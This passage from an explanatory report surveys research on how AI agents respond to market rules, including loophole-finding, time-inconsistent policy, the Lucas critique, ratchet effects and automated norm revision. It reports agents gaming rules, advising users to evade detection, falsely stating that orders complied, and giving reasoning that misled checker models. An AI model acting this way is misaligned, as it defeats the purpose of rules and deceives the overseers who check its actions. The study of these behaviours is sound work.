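| Many plans in a single pass | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting, with each loophole banned once found | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolving a population of plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |

Training gave the best results on the real regulations, but the untrained model already found more than half of those loopholes when the researchers sampled enough plans. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the model trained there. Most of the ability was evidently present before training, so the operator has to expect gaming from any agent that searches widely for profitable plans, whether or not its owner trains it on profits. Training on the real regulations also helped on the other two sets, where the best version of that model beat models trained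 directly on each set by more than 15 percentage points.

The models may also have read about the real loopholes, which were public knowledge. The invented worlds partly control for this, and the model still found about half of the loopholes in them.

Liu and colleagues multiplied the negative terms in the scoring method by factors from 0 to 20. With larger penalties, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found nearly as many. One would expect this of gaming, because a plan that satisfies the wording mostly avoids the penalties, however large they are. Penalties deter violations, but preventing gaming requires closing the gap in the wording or covering it with a standard that refers to the rule's purpose.

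An agent's own judgment is not much of a safeguard either. Models often refused when Liu and colleagues asked them outright for loopholes, but almost never refused to write a plan that maximized the score. When asked whether its own strategies were exploitative, the trained model flagged only 37% of them.

The difference between gaming a rule and violating it can be small. For an environment about airline tickets, the model proposed "hidden city" bookings, in which a traveller buys a cheaper ticket to another city with a stopover at the real destination and gets off there. It also advised against linking the booking to a frequent-flyer account, which the airline could suspend for breaking its terms. A traveller who is only using a gap in the rules has less reason to avoid detection.

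A language model judged both the consequences and the loophole matches. Human reviewers agreed with the matches in 93 of 100 cases. The simulated institutions are much simpler than real ones, and the researchers trained only fairly small open models. They describe their results as evidence of a mechanism rather than a measure of economic damage.

### Does the text of a rule change what a trader does?

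Some agents break rules because they don't know them or apply them badly. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated stock market. An agent starts with $100,000 and makes three decisions a day for ten days. Depending on the setting, the rules may limit how far the price can move in a day, ban short selling or stop an agent from reselling shares on the day it bought them. Software checks every order and rejects those that break a rule, so the researchers can count attempted violations without letting any succeed.

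In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers removed the rules from DeepSeek V4 Pro's prompt but kept enforcing them. Attempts to break a rule rose from 10.0% to 21.7% of orders. Stating the rules in the prompt therefore prevented roughly half of the attempts. The agent traded about as often in both conditions, so it didn't comply simply by staying out of the market. But the test covered only one model and can't show whether the agent chose to obey the rules or just needed to know them, because an agent that has never seen a price limit can break it without meaning to.

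An agent can also know a rule and fail to apply it. In one session with a 10% daily limit, a share had risen from $102.30 to $118.10. The agent noted that this 15.4% rise was far above the limit, then ordered a sale at that price and stated that the order complied with all the rules. The order broke a second rule because the agent had bought 100 of its 900 shares that day. The prompt didn't show when it had bought them. None of the three theories covers an agent that recites a rule correctly but misapplies it, or one that lacks the facts it needs to comply.

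Newer models still made such mistakes. Rule breaches made up 8.0% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 11.8% from Kimi K3. These averages count a session without orders as a session without breaches, which greatly affects Astra's figures. The software rejected 3.2% of Astra's orders when the prompt told it to be conservative and 14.6% when the prompt told it to be aggressive, but Astra placed no orders at all in 85% of the conservative sessions. In the conservative sessions where it did trade, the rejection rate works out at about 21%, although there were only about eleven of these. The conservative prompt made Astra trade less, but there is no sign that it made Astra's orders more likely to follow the rules.

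An agent's explanation can also mislead whoever checks its orders. Luo and colleagues asked other models to judge 128 orders that the software had rejected. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of them when it saw only the rules, the trader's position and the order, and 19 when it also read the trader's reasons. When told to check each claim against the records, it approved 2. The other three models showed no clear effect of this kind.

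### Why a written ban worked for buyers and not for the Cournot firms

The imperative rule was enough to make most of the purchasing agents comply, but the written ban on collusion did not consistently change how the Cournot firms behaved. No experiment has compared the two situations directly, so any explanation is an inference. The difference most likely comes from what each rule requires an agent to do.

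Whether a purchasing agent complies depends only on its single choice of supplier. The supplier list shows which ones hold the certificate, so the agent can tell before it buys whether a purchase is allowed. A Cournot firm cannot check its choice this way, because whether its output counts as dividing the market also depends on its rival's output and on the pattern over many rounds. Even an agent that treats the ban as binding may therefore not know which quantities to submit.

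The notices to diversify that the Cournot firms received fit this explanation, because a firm can diversify by itself, but the notices came with fines. The two experiments also used different models and prompts, and the Cournot firms saw the results of earlier rounds, which may have reinforced their habits. The trader that ignored a visible price limit shows that a rule about a single act can also fail, at least when the agent has to make a calculation.

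Researchers could test the explanation by swapping the two kinds of rule. They could require each Cournot firm to make at least 20 units of each product. They could also tell purchasing agents in several offices that no supplier may receive more than half of the company's spending over a year. If the explanation is right, the Cournot firms should comply more often than they did with the ban, and the purchasing agents less often than they did with the certificate rule. The Cournot firms' clearer rule would be easier to get around, because both firms could make the required 20 units and still hold back enough output to raise the price.

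## How do agents behave when they know the rules can change?

An agent that expects a rule to change may respond before it does. If a shop's agent expects a tighter limit on price rises next week, it may raise its prices today. An agent may also try to influence the change. If the site will base next year's fees on this year's sales, a shop has a reason to sell less this year.

### Promises that an operator will want to break

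Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy for each new situation than by following a suitable rule, even if it wants the best for society and knows exactly what its policies do.

One of their examples is a flood plain. Society is best off if nobody builds there, but once houses exist, it is worth paying for dams. The government can announce that it will never build dams, but people who expect it to do whatever is best at the time will build houses anyway, and the government will then build the dams. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because the government has reason to adopt it at the start and to abandon it later. A credible commitment not to build dams would keep people from building on the flood plain, and so would a law against building houses there.

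The Cournot market has a similar problem. The threat of suspension may deter collusion, but suspending one of two firms leaves buyers with a monopoly. An operator that cares about buyers therefore has reason not to suspend a firm after a violation, and a firm that foresees this has little reason to fear suspension. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a program applied the sanctions mechanically, which reduces the temptation to waive them.

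Broken promises can also discourage investment. Suppose a shop must spend $3,000 to connect its stock system to a marketplace, where it would make $10,000 before the marketplace's fee. With a fee of $5,000, the shop gains $2,000 and the marketplace gains $5,000. But once the shop has spent the $3,000, the marketplace can raise the fee to almost $10,000 and the shop will still stay, because leaving wouldn't recover the money. A shop that expects this won't join, so neither side earns anything.

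Kydland and Prescott express the problem with two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies, *x*₁ and *x*₂ the agents' decisions, and *S* the social objective. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes *x*₁ as given and satisfies

∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*x*₂/∂π₂ + ∂*S*/∂π₂ = 0

But the agents looked ahead when they chose *x*₁, so it depends on the π₂ they expected. The best plan made in advance takes this into account:

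∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*x*₂/∂π₂ + ∂*S*/∂π₂ + ∂*x*₁/∂π₂ · (∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + ∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁) = 0

In the marketplace, *x*₁ is the decision to join and π₂ is the later fee. The two conditions agree only if the extra term is zero, for example when nobody's early decision depends on the later policy.

Their main application was inflation. In the model they used, unemployment *u* differs from its normal rate *u*\* only when inflation *x* differs from the rate people expected, *x*ᵉ:

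*u* = λ(*x*ᵉ − *x*) + *u*\*

Suppose inflation 4 points above expectations lowers unemployment by 2 points (λ = 0.5). A government is then tempted to raise inflation by surprise, but people come to expect this, and the country ends up with high inflation and normal unemployment. A government that had to keep prices stable would have the same unemployment without the inflation.

Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. It therefore doesn't require a greedy government or a conflict between groups, and even a well-meaning operator can face it.

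### Why past behaviour is a poor guide to a new rule

An operator that wants to revise a rule will probably look at its records to predict what agents will do. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained why this can fail. Economists had been estimating from past data how people respond to policy, then using the estimates to predict the effects of new policies. But people chose those responses under the old policy and may choose differently under a new one. In Lucas's notation, the economy follows

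*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* stands for policy and other outside influences, and ε is chance. The numbers in θ describe behaviour, and they depend on λ, which here describes the policy rule. The usual method treated θ as constant. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

One of Lucas's examples is a temporary tax surcharge. If people base their spending on their long-run income, a surcharge that they know will soon end hardly reduces what they spend. A model estimated from lasting changes in income would predict a larger fall.

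The operator of the heater market could be surprised in the same way. Suppose the market's records show that sellers' agents wait for a shortage to begin before they raise prices. The operator calculates that a limit of 1% an hour during shortages would hold a $100 heater to about $104 after four hours. But once the agents know about the new limit, they have reason to raise prices before the shortage starts, while the 5% limit still applies. Four hours of 5% increases would bring the heater to about $122. The records didn't show this behaviour because no agent had gained from it before.

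Revising the rule again after each surprise may not help. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that offers firms a tax credit for investment. Economists estimate how firms respond, the government calculates the best credit as though that response were fixed, the firms adjust, and the economists estimate again. This process usually settled down, but in every such case they found a simple rule that did better. In one example, the first two revisions improved the economy, the results worsened after the third, and the final policy was clearly worse than keeping the credit constant. In another, the fluctuations grew with every revision. An operator that adjusts a limit each week using the previous week's records is following much the same process, so early success is weak evidence of how the process will end.

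Economists disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) cites a 2005 study by Rudebusch, which found that it had modest importance for models of monetary policy, and a 2001 study by Lindé, which found that a common test could not detect the problem in small samples. Simulated agents also show signs of the problem. According to *LLM Economist* (2025), taxpayers played by language models change how strongly they respond to tax when the rates change, so the best rate keeps moving.

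Lucas also argued that people's responses should be easier to predict when a government announces a new rule and people understand it. Economists can then try to work out how people will adapt. If policy changes without any announced pattern, people learn about it only gradually and at different speeds. Lucas argued that nobody can measure in advance what such a policy will do, but he didn't claim that rules always produce better results than an official's judgment.

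Unlike a government, the operator of an AI market can test a proposed rule by running the same agents in a copy of the market. The operator would have to tell the agents about the rule and give them time to adapt to it. Even then, the agents' owners could give them different instructions once real money is at stake.

### Buyers that refuse now to pay less later

Suppose a seller offers an item in each of two rounds to a buyer who values it at either 10 or 2. The seller doesn't know which. At a fixed price of 6, a high-value buyer buys twice and pays 12, while a low-value buyer never buys.

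An adaptive seller also charges 6 in the first round, but then charges 10 after a purchase or 2 after a refusal. A high-value buyer that buys at once gains 10 − 6 = 4 and then nothing, because it pays its full value in the second round. If it refuses, it gains 10 − 2 = 8 one round later. How much that is worth depends on its discount factor δ, the weight it gives to a gain one round away. Refusing is better if

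8δ > 4

which means that δ is above one half. Every buyer then refuses at 6 and buys at 2, so the seller earns 2 from each of them. If *h* is the share of high-value buyers, the fixed price earns 12*h* per buyer on average, which is more than 2 when *h* is above one sixth.

Adapting earns more when buyers are short-sighted, with δ below one half. High-value buyers pay 6 + 10 = 16 and the others pay 2. If *h* is the share of high-value buyers, the average payment is 2 + 14*h*, which is always more than 12*h*.

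Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which an agent holds back because doing well now brings worse terms later. Here the formula is fixed and only the price changes, but the buyer has the same reason to refuse if a manager revises the price the way the formula does.

Instead of fixing the price at 6, a seller that knew the mix of buyers could charge 10 throughout and earn 20*h*, or charge 2 throughout and earn 4, twice what the adaptive seller gets from patient buyers. The adaptive seller changes its price to learn about the buyers, but patient buyers prevent this by all refusing at first.

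*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) analyses the general problem. Its example is online advertising, where an automated bidder may buy thousands of ad views a day from one seller. A standard learning algorithm tries different prices and moves towards those that earn the most. If a buyer accepts only very low prices, the algorithm learns to charge them. By the usual measure it has performed well, because no other fixed price would have earned more given the buyer's decisions. Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer, and call the shortfall strategic regret. They assume that the seller announces its algorithm and the buyer chooses the best response.

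The shortfall depends on the buyer's patience. If each round counts for γ times as much as the one before, the buyer's effective horizon over *T* rounds is

*T*_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(*T*−1)

For any algorithm the seller uses, there is some buyer against which its strategic regret is at least *T*_γ/12. If a buyer doesn't discount, *T*_γ equals *T*, and the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The seller can still gather information about such a buyer but can't profit from it, because the buyer adjusts to how the seller uses it.

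Learning can work when buyers are impatient. One of the paper's algorithms suits a buyer whose value never changes. It starts at the highest possible price, 1, and lowers the price after each refusal. The recommended cut for 10,000 rounds is about 1%. An honest buyer with a value of 0.50 would start buying in round 71. An impatient buyer with the same value (γ = 0.9) would wait until at most round 81 and pay about 0.45, so the seller would earn at least 4,475 of the 5,000 it could have earned at a fixed price of 0.50. A patient buyer (γ = 1) would do best to refuse about 530 times, until the price was about 0.005, and would then pay only about 50 in total.

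For buyers whose values vary, the researchers propose an algorithm that works in phases, each twice as long as the last. It starts each phase by trying every price for a set number of rounds, then charges the price that earned the most for the rest of the phase. After the trial, the buyer's decisions don't affect any future price, so it has no reason to refuse a good offer. To mislead the seller during the trial, the buyer has to give up good purchases, and a longer trial means giving up more of them.

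Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are impatient because an ad loses value quickly after someone has looked at a product. Sellers on a marketplace have less reason to hurry. An owner who discounts the future by 10% a year discounts it by only about 0.2% a week, so an operator that revises fees weekly is dealing with very patient firms. The firms' LLM agents may be less far-sighted, since many of the purchasing agents in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment ignored a simple comparison of costs. But an owner can instruct its agent to refuse early offers, and an adaptive formula that works at first may fail once owners learn to do this.

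An agent has no incentive to mislead if its behaviour doesn't affect its own terms. Amin and colleagues note that buyers have no reason to mislead a seller that meets a new buyer every round and sets prices based only on earlier buyers' behaviour. A marketplace could similarly calculate each owner's fee without using that owner's sales. It would have to count all of an owner's accounts together and have enough owners that a few couldn't coordinate to lower each other's fees.

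### Firms that search for the edge of a rule

When software can read a rule, firms can find its exact limit more easily, and an operator may respond by moving the limit. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates this with markets of 80 firms over 240 periods. Each firm has a risk score for its conduct, which the law initially limits to 0.58. Firms choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. They learn from their profits and copy successful rivals.

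Two of the regimes keep the rule fixed, one with a vague limit and one with a clear, machine-readable limit. Under ordinary updates, the regulator changes the limit and the rate of audits when harm rises or when firms appear to crowd near the limit. A learning regulator learns by trial and error when to tighten, relax or audit. The anti-gaming design combines updates with random variation in the audits and an outcome check that can trigger an intervention when conduct seems harmful, even if it is within the limit. The random variation and the check don't increase the expected number of audits.

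The table shows averages over the last 30% of each run, with 30 runs per regime. "Just inside" means at the limit or no more than 0.045 below it, and the last column is an index of how much the rules changed.

| Regime | Firms just inside the limit | Consumer harm | Firms over the limit | Rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 | 22.3% | 0 |
| Clear, fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 | 27.1% | 0 |
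| Clear, ordinary updates | 40.9% | 0.194 | 22.4% | 0.244 |
| Clear, learning regulator | 38.2% | 0.183 | 18.5% | 3.111 |
| Clear, anti-gaming design | 38.0% | 0.177 | 21.1% | 0.200 |

Compared with the clear fixed rule, ordinary updates lowered harm by about 4% but left crowding near the limit almost unchanged. The difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Many firms moved to the new limit. The learning regulator did better on both measures, but it changed the rules about 13 times as much as ordinary updates did.

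The anti-gaming design lowered harm by about 12%, mostly because of the outcome check. In a separate set of 12 runs, harm was 0.177 with the full design, 0.179 without the random variation and 0.197 without the check. Firms still chose strategies at the edge of the rule or beyond it about 80% of the time, down from 87%.

The least harmful regime in the table was the vague rule that never changed. An operator should check the model's assumptions before deciding to write vague rules on this basis. None of the numbers come from real firms. The model assumes a cost and a level of harm for every strategy. Doing more than required costs a firm 0.210 and causes harm of 0.030, while staying barely inside the limit costs 0.042 and causes harm of 0.165. The model also assumes that clear rules make firms adjust faster, copy each other more and do more harm through loopholes. Under the vague rule, 36.7%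 of firms were just inside the limit. That share rose to 37.6% when only the precision of the enforcement signal improved, and to 41.3% when the other assumptions about clear rules applied as well, so most of the increase came from those other assumptions.

Much of the simulated behaviour was also open violation rather than gaming. Firms under the clear fixed rule chose it about half the time in variants with weaker and stronger penalties. Because the firms learn from past profits rather than from the regulator's update formula, the simulation doesn't test whether they would hold back in advance, as the patient buyers do.

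### Can an unused model change the rules?

An agent may be able to influence a rule without acting, if the operator responds to what the agent could do. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) examines a regulator that chooses a market's rules after seeing which language models are available. Two parties, Alice and Bob, each pick a model to act for them. For every possible set of rules, the regulator predicts their choices by finding the Nash equilibria, in which neither party would gain by switching models alone. It then adopts the rules with the best predicted outcome.

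In one bargaining example, the regulator wants the most equal split, and a fairness score of 1 means each side gets half. At first there are four models, and the fairest rules keep each side from knowing how much delay costs the other. Then Alice releases a fifth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which both sides may use.

| Situation | Alice's model | Bob's model | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
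|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After it, under the old rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| After it, under the new rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

If the regulator kept the old rules, Alice would use the new model and the outcome would be less fair. The regulator therefore switches to rules under which both sides know the costs of delay, and then nobody uses the new model. The release still leaves Alice better off and Bob worse off. So, at least in this setting, a model can change the regulator's choice even if nobody uses it.

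Under the old rules, Bob would have got only 0.40, so the change protected him from part of the loss. Alice gains from the release in either case. This example therefore does not show that the regulator should have promised never to change the rules. A regulator that changed rules only for a gain in fairness of at least 0.02 would also have kept the old rules, because the gain here was 0.014.

Shapira and colleagues compared outcomes before and after adding a model in more than 50,000 cases for each type of game and regulatory goal. They report that this pattern accounts for up to about three in ten of the cases in which one side gained and the other lost. Allowing the regulator to ban one model made the pattern more common. In bargaining games with a fairness goal, its share rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. A ban gives the regulator more policies to choose from, so a release can shift its choice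 in more ways. The share eventually fell when the regulator could ban many models.

All the comparisons use the same 13 models, none newer than early 2025. The underlying benchmark has about 80,000 games, or roughly 17 for each pairing of models under each set of rules. The simulated regulator switches rules however small the predicted gain, so some of its switches may reflect chance differences in the data. A real operator would probably be slower to react. The study also contains no evidence that anyone has released a model for this purpose, and the developers of these 13 released them for other reasons.

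### How to keep change predictable

An operator can publish the formula by which it will revise a rule. Agents can then forecast the revisions, and the operator can better guess how agents will respond. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules partly because people can see when a policymaker departs from them. But agents can also exploit the formula. If a site tightens its price limit whenever prices rise by more than 3% on average in a week, a few large sellers may be able to hold the average rise at 2.9%.

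With a notice period, agents know a new rule before it applies. Kydland and Prescott suggest that new fiscal and monetary rules could take effect two years after Congress passes them, with faster changes allowed in emergencies. The delay would prevent a government from exploiting its latest opportunity for a surprise.

In the fishery, delaying a rule change can greatly reduce the total catch. After disease has cut the large fishery's stock to 60, the operator wants to replace the cap of 50 with a rule to leave at least 50 fish in the water. If the new rule applies immediately, the agent catches 210 fish over five rounds. With one round's notice, it takes the 50 fish the old cap still allows and leaves 10. It then has to stop fishing for two rounds while the stock recovers, and takes 30 in the fourth round and 50 in the fifth. Its total is 130 fish, 80 fewer than without the notice.

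Limiting the size of each change can make it less worthwhile to hold back. Suppose the seller in the two-round example may move its price by at most *s* after the first round. A high-value buyer that buys at 6 gains 4 now and 4 − *s* later, while one that refuses gains 4 + *s* later. Buying at once is at least as good if

4 + δ(4 − *s*) ≥ δ(4 + *s*), or *s* ≤ 2/δ

The buyer refuses at any δ above one half because the original seller moves its price by 4. If the seller moves its price by 2 instead and δ = 0.9, the buyer buys at 6 and again at 8.

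Random timing can have the same effect. Suppose the seller tosses a coin after the first round and revises the price only if it lands heads. With δ = 0.9, a high-value buyer that buys at once expects to gain 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8, compared with 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 if it refuses. The table shows the seller's average revenue per buyer if half the buyers have the high value.

| Pricing after the first round | Patient buyers (δ = 0.9) | Short-sighted buyers (δ below 0.5) |
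|---|---|---|
| Stays at 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Changes to 10 or 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Changes by 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Changes to 10 or 2 on heads | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Small steps reduce the seller's gain from short-sighted buyers, and low-value buyers never get the item because the price falls only to 4. Over many rounds, a single refusal lowers every later price, so the steps would have to be even smaller. Limiting the size of steps also slows the response to a crisis. A site that may change its hourly limit by only one percentage point a week needs four weeks to go from 5% to 1%.

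*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) attributes another argument for small changes to Leeper and Zha. If a change is so modest that the public takes a long time to notice it, estimates from past behaviour remain roughly valid. This is less reassuring when the public is made up of AI agents that read every announcement and soon infer from several small changes in the same direction where the rule is heading.

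Random timing makes it harder to rush in just before a change, but it also keeps agents from planning around the date. If a fair coin decides whether the rule changes, even an agent that knows this can do no better than forecast a 50% chance, for a Brier score of 0.25, whereas a published schedule allows a score of zero. Sellers may also suspect that the operator picks dates that suit it, so it should publish the odds and use a draw that others can check. He recommends choosing at random which firms to review, without hiding what the rule requires, so that a firm would know the limit it has to meet but not when it will be checked.

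## How can rules be adjusted automatically from observed outcomes?

Software can revise a rule far more often than people can, but someone first has to give it an objective. In most methods, the software then observes what the agents do, compares the result with the objective, and proposes and applies a change. The agents respond, and the cycle repeats. The methods differ in what the software measures, when it acts and what it may change.

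| Method | What it measures | When it acts | What it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum's base fee | How full the last block was | After every block | One price |
| Re-pricing traffic fines | Trip times and halted cars | When results fall short of a target | The fine |
| Rewriting traffic rules from records | Which journeys an evaluator labelled good | After a batch of journeys | The rule's scope and limit |
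| Training a tax planner | The welfare of simulated workers | Every simulated tax year | Tax rates |
| Evolving written rules | Output, survival and conflict in a simulation | Before the rules take effect | The whole text |

### A price that follows a formula

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together and extend one block of transactions at a time. Users pay for the computation their transactions need, which Ethereum measures in gas, and every transaction has to pay at least the base fee per unit of gas. If *b* is the current base fee, *g* the gas used in the block and *T* the target, the next fee is

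*b*′ = *b*[1 + (1/8)(*g* − *T*)/*T*]

A block can hold at most twice the target. If the fee is 100, a full block raises it to 112.5 and an empty block lowers it to 87.5. An agent therefore knows the next fee to within 12.5%, although six full blocks in a row would double the fee. The rule is fixed because its formula never changes, even though the fee changes several times a minute.

Whether the fee settles depends on how strongly users respond to it. Suppose that, near the fee at which demand equals the target, a 1% rise in the fee cuts demand by ε%. Each block then multiplies the fee's distance from that level by about

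1 − ε/8

If ε is 2, the distance shrinks by a quarter with every block. If ε is above 8, the fee overshoots, and above 16 each overshoot is larger than the last. Human users differ in what they will pay, which keeps ε low, but thousands of copies of one AI agent might all have the same cut-off. Suppose they fill every block at any fee up to 100 and send nothing above that. The fee then moves between 87.5 and 112.5 forever, and about 53% of blocks are full while the rest are empty. Average use is only 6% above the target, so an operator that looked only at the average would miss the problem. Replacing 1/8 with 1/16 would halve the swings, but the fee would then take twelve full blocks instead of six to double when demand surges.

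Agents can also lower the fee by waiting. Suppose demand is steady at the target and the fee is 100. If all the agents hold back their transactions for one block, the fee falls to 87.5. They can then all transact at that price in the next block. This fills the block but raises the fee to only 98.4, and they can wait again. By the tenth round they pay about 76, unless the lower fee has attracted new users. Nobody has to enforce the waiting, because an agent that transacts early pays more. Whoever assembles the blocks could also lower the fee by leaving transactions out, but would lose the tips that users pay on top of the base fee.

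### Revising norms while agents act

Adjusting the base fee means changing a single number, while research on normative multi-agent systems studies rules with more parts and how to decide which part to change.

In some environments, no fixed set of permissions works. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) proves this with an ecosystem in which no agent may starve forever. In a simpler example, two agents need a food source that can feed only one at a time. A rule that always admits the same agent starves the other, and a rule that admits either may let one agent win every time. A rule that makes them alternate works, but it has to record whose turn it is. A designer can write that rule in advance, so the proof shows that rules may need memory, but not that they need revision. Revision becomes necessary when the designer doesn't know beforehand which rule will work.

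Dell'Anna and colleagues sort revisions by the behaviour they allow. A relaxed norm allows everything the old norm did and more, a tightened norm allows less, and any other rewriting is an alteration. On their 10 km road, where cars that obey the 15 km/h limit miss the 35-minute target, the operator could raise the limit to 20 km/h, which makes the trip 30 minutes. It could also end the limit halfway, leaving cars 15 minutes to cover the second half at an average of at least 20 km/h. If the limit applied only in heavy traffic, drivers would still be late whenever traffic was heavy. Re-pricing keeps the norm and changes only the fine.

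Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, automate re-pricing on a simulated ring road. The objectives are short trips and few halted cars. From traffic records, a Bayesian network (a model of how the probabilities of several events depend on each other) estimates how often the road meets both objectives when drivers obey the speed limit and when they break it. It does this separately for light and heavy traffic, with and without an obstacle. If *O* means that the road meets the objectives, then

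P(*O*) = P(*O* | obeyed) P(obeyed) + P(*O* | violated) P(violated)

Suppose the road meets the objectives 90% of the time when drivers obey the rule and 40% when they break it, and the violation rate is 90%. P(*O*) is then 45%. To raise it to 75%, the operator has to cut the violation rate to 30%. The program picks the fine using information about the drivers. If 60% of them would pay up to 2 to speed, 30% would pay up to 3 and 10% would pay nothing, raising the fine from 2 to 3 leaves only the 30% who would pay 3 still speeding.

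With four possible fines in each of four traffic situations, there are 256 combinations. This method needed about 5 steps on average to find one that met the target, and a simpler version that only works out whether to raise or lower the fine needed about 15. Three searches that ignore the traffic records needed an average of 92 steps, but one very slow search accounts for much of that figure, and the best of the three needed 31.

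Sometimes the rule needs to change rather than the fine for breaking it. With mostly cautious drivers and a limit of 3 metres a second (about 11 km/h), only 10 of the 256 combinations met the target, and all ten required some drivers to break the limit in at least three of the four traffic situations. The limit seems too low, but a program allowed to change only fines can't raise it.

The estimates can also get cause and effect backwards. Nobody can speed in a traffic jam, so the records will show speeding mostly when traffic flows well, and the program may estimate that speeding improves the flow. Analyzing light and heavy traffic separately reduces this error but may not remove it. The method also assumes that the operator sees every violation and knows what each type of driver would pay. In a market, a shop's owner has good reason to hide how large a fine the shop's agent would accept.

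*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to revise norms without knowledge of the agents' preferences. Each norm has a starting condition, a prohibited state and an end point, as in "from kilometre 2 to kilometre 7, no vehicle may exceed 70 km/h". A person or a program labels each recorded journey good or bad. The revision program then searches for a norm that the good journeys comply with and the bad ones violate. It generates many looser, tighter and otherwise altered versions of the current norm and keeps the one that sorts the journeys most accurately.

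Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues tested their norm revision program in 100 simulations of a 10 km highway, each with 1,500 vehicles. A journey was good if it took less than seven and a half minutes and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stayed below a threshold. The program was given each journey's label, good or bad, but not this definition. The original speed limits, which the researchers chose at random, classified 54% of journeys correctly on average. The altered versions averaged 45%, although the best reached 100%. Most automatic changes would therefore have made the norm worse, and the benefit came from choosing among them. The researchers report that the norms they finally chose were significantly more accurate than the originals.

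A norm that accurately separates slow journeys from fast ones in past records may not improve new journeys. Vehicles in a jam are close together, so violations of a ban on driving within 10 metres of the vehicle ahead might identify slow journeys very accurately, whether or not close driving caused the jam. The records also come from drivers who were responding to the old norm, and they may behave differently under a new one.

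### Training a tax planner together with the taxpayers

One way to account for agents' responses to a new rule is to let simulated agents learn alongside the program that sets it. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) did this for income tax, using reinforcement learning to train neural networks for both the taxpayers and the tax planner. This work predates the current generation of LLM agents.

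In their simulated economy, four or ten agents collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. Some earn much more from building than others. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. The planner can see trades but not the agents' skills. If τ is the set of tax rates and *W* is social welfare, the planner's problem is to choose τ to maximize

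*W*(τ, *a*\*(τ))

where *a*\*(τ) is what the agents do when each of them maximizes its own utility under τ. An agent's utility rises with its money, at a diminishing rate, and falls with the work it does. For *W*, the researchers used either total utility weighted towards low earners or equality multiplied by productivity.

Training the planner and the agents at the same time is unstable, because whenever the planner changes a tax rate, the agents' best way to work changes too. A good tax looks poor until the agents have adapted to it, so the planner may drop it. The agents also experiment, which makes results harder for the planner and the other agents to interpret.

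Zheng and colleagues stabilized training in two ways. They gradually introduced a utility penalty for working, and then taxes, because an agent that loses utility every time it works may stop trying before it learns how to earn. They also had the planner set highly random taxes at first, so that the agents learned to respond to a wide range of rates before the planner began to optimize. The planner could then evaluate each tax against responses close to the agents' best.

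The main comparison is with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of income and how strongly income responds to tax (its elasticity). The planner found almost the same rates as the formula in a simple economy that satisfies the formula's assumptions. In the building economy, the planner did better than the formula.

| Gain over the Saez tax | 4 agents | 10 agents |
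|---|---|---|
| Weighted utility | 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The Saez formula did worse partly because it treats taxpayers as independent. Raising the rate on high incomes reduced the earnings of agents who never reached that bracket, because the best builder then bought less wood and stone from them. The comparison is reasonably fair, since the researchers gave the formula the elasticity that worked best for it, about 3, rather than the 0.87 that an ordinary regression on the simulated data would have given.

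The first version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) reports a 16% gain in equality times productivity with simulated agents. Results were less clear when people recruited online played the game for money. The planner's tax did only about as well as the Saez tax on the same measure, although it did better on weighted welfare.

The simulated agents also learned to avoid tax. The planner's rates were highest on middle incomes and lower above them, so an agent could save by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. Suppose the rate is 10% on the first 40 coins, 50% on the next 120 and 10% on everything above. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 128 in total. If it earns 320 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 80. The researchers saw no such avoidance under a version of the US federal tax, whose rates rise with income. The planner still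 achieved higher welfare overall. The researchers also could not explain its rates intuitively, which would make them hard to defend to a taxpayer.

### Planners that use language models

The *LLM Economist* keeps the two levels but replaces the trained networks with a prompted language model, Llama 3.1 8B. It simulates up to 100 workers, who choose their weekly hours. Each has an income drawn from US census data and a short biography, for example as an entrepreneur who resents high taxes. The planner receives a summary of past results, including the best tax so far, and can change each tax rate by at most 20 percentage points at a time. Its weights never change, so it learns only from the information in its prompt.

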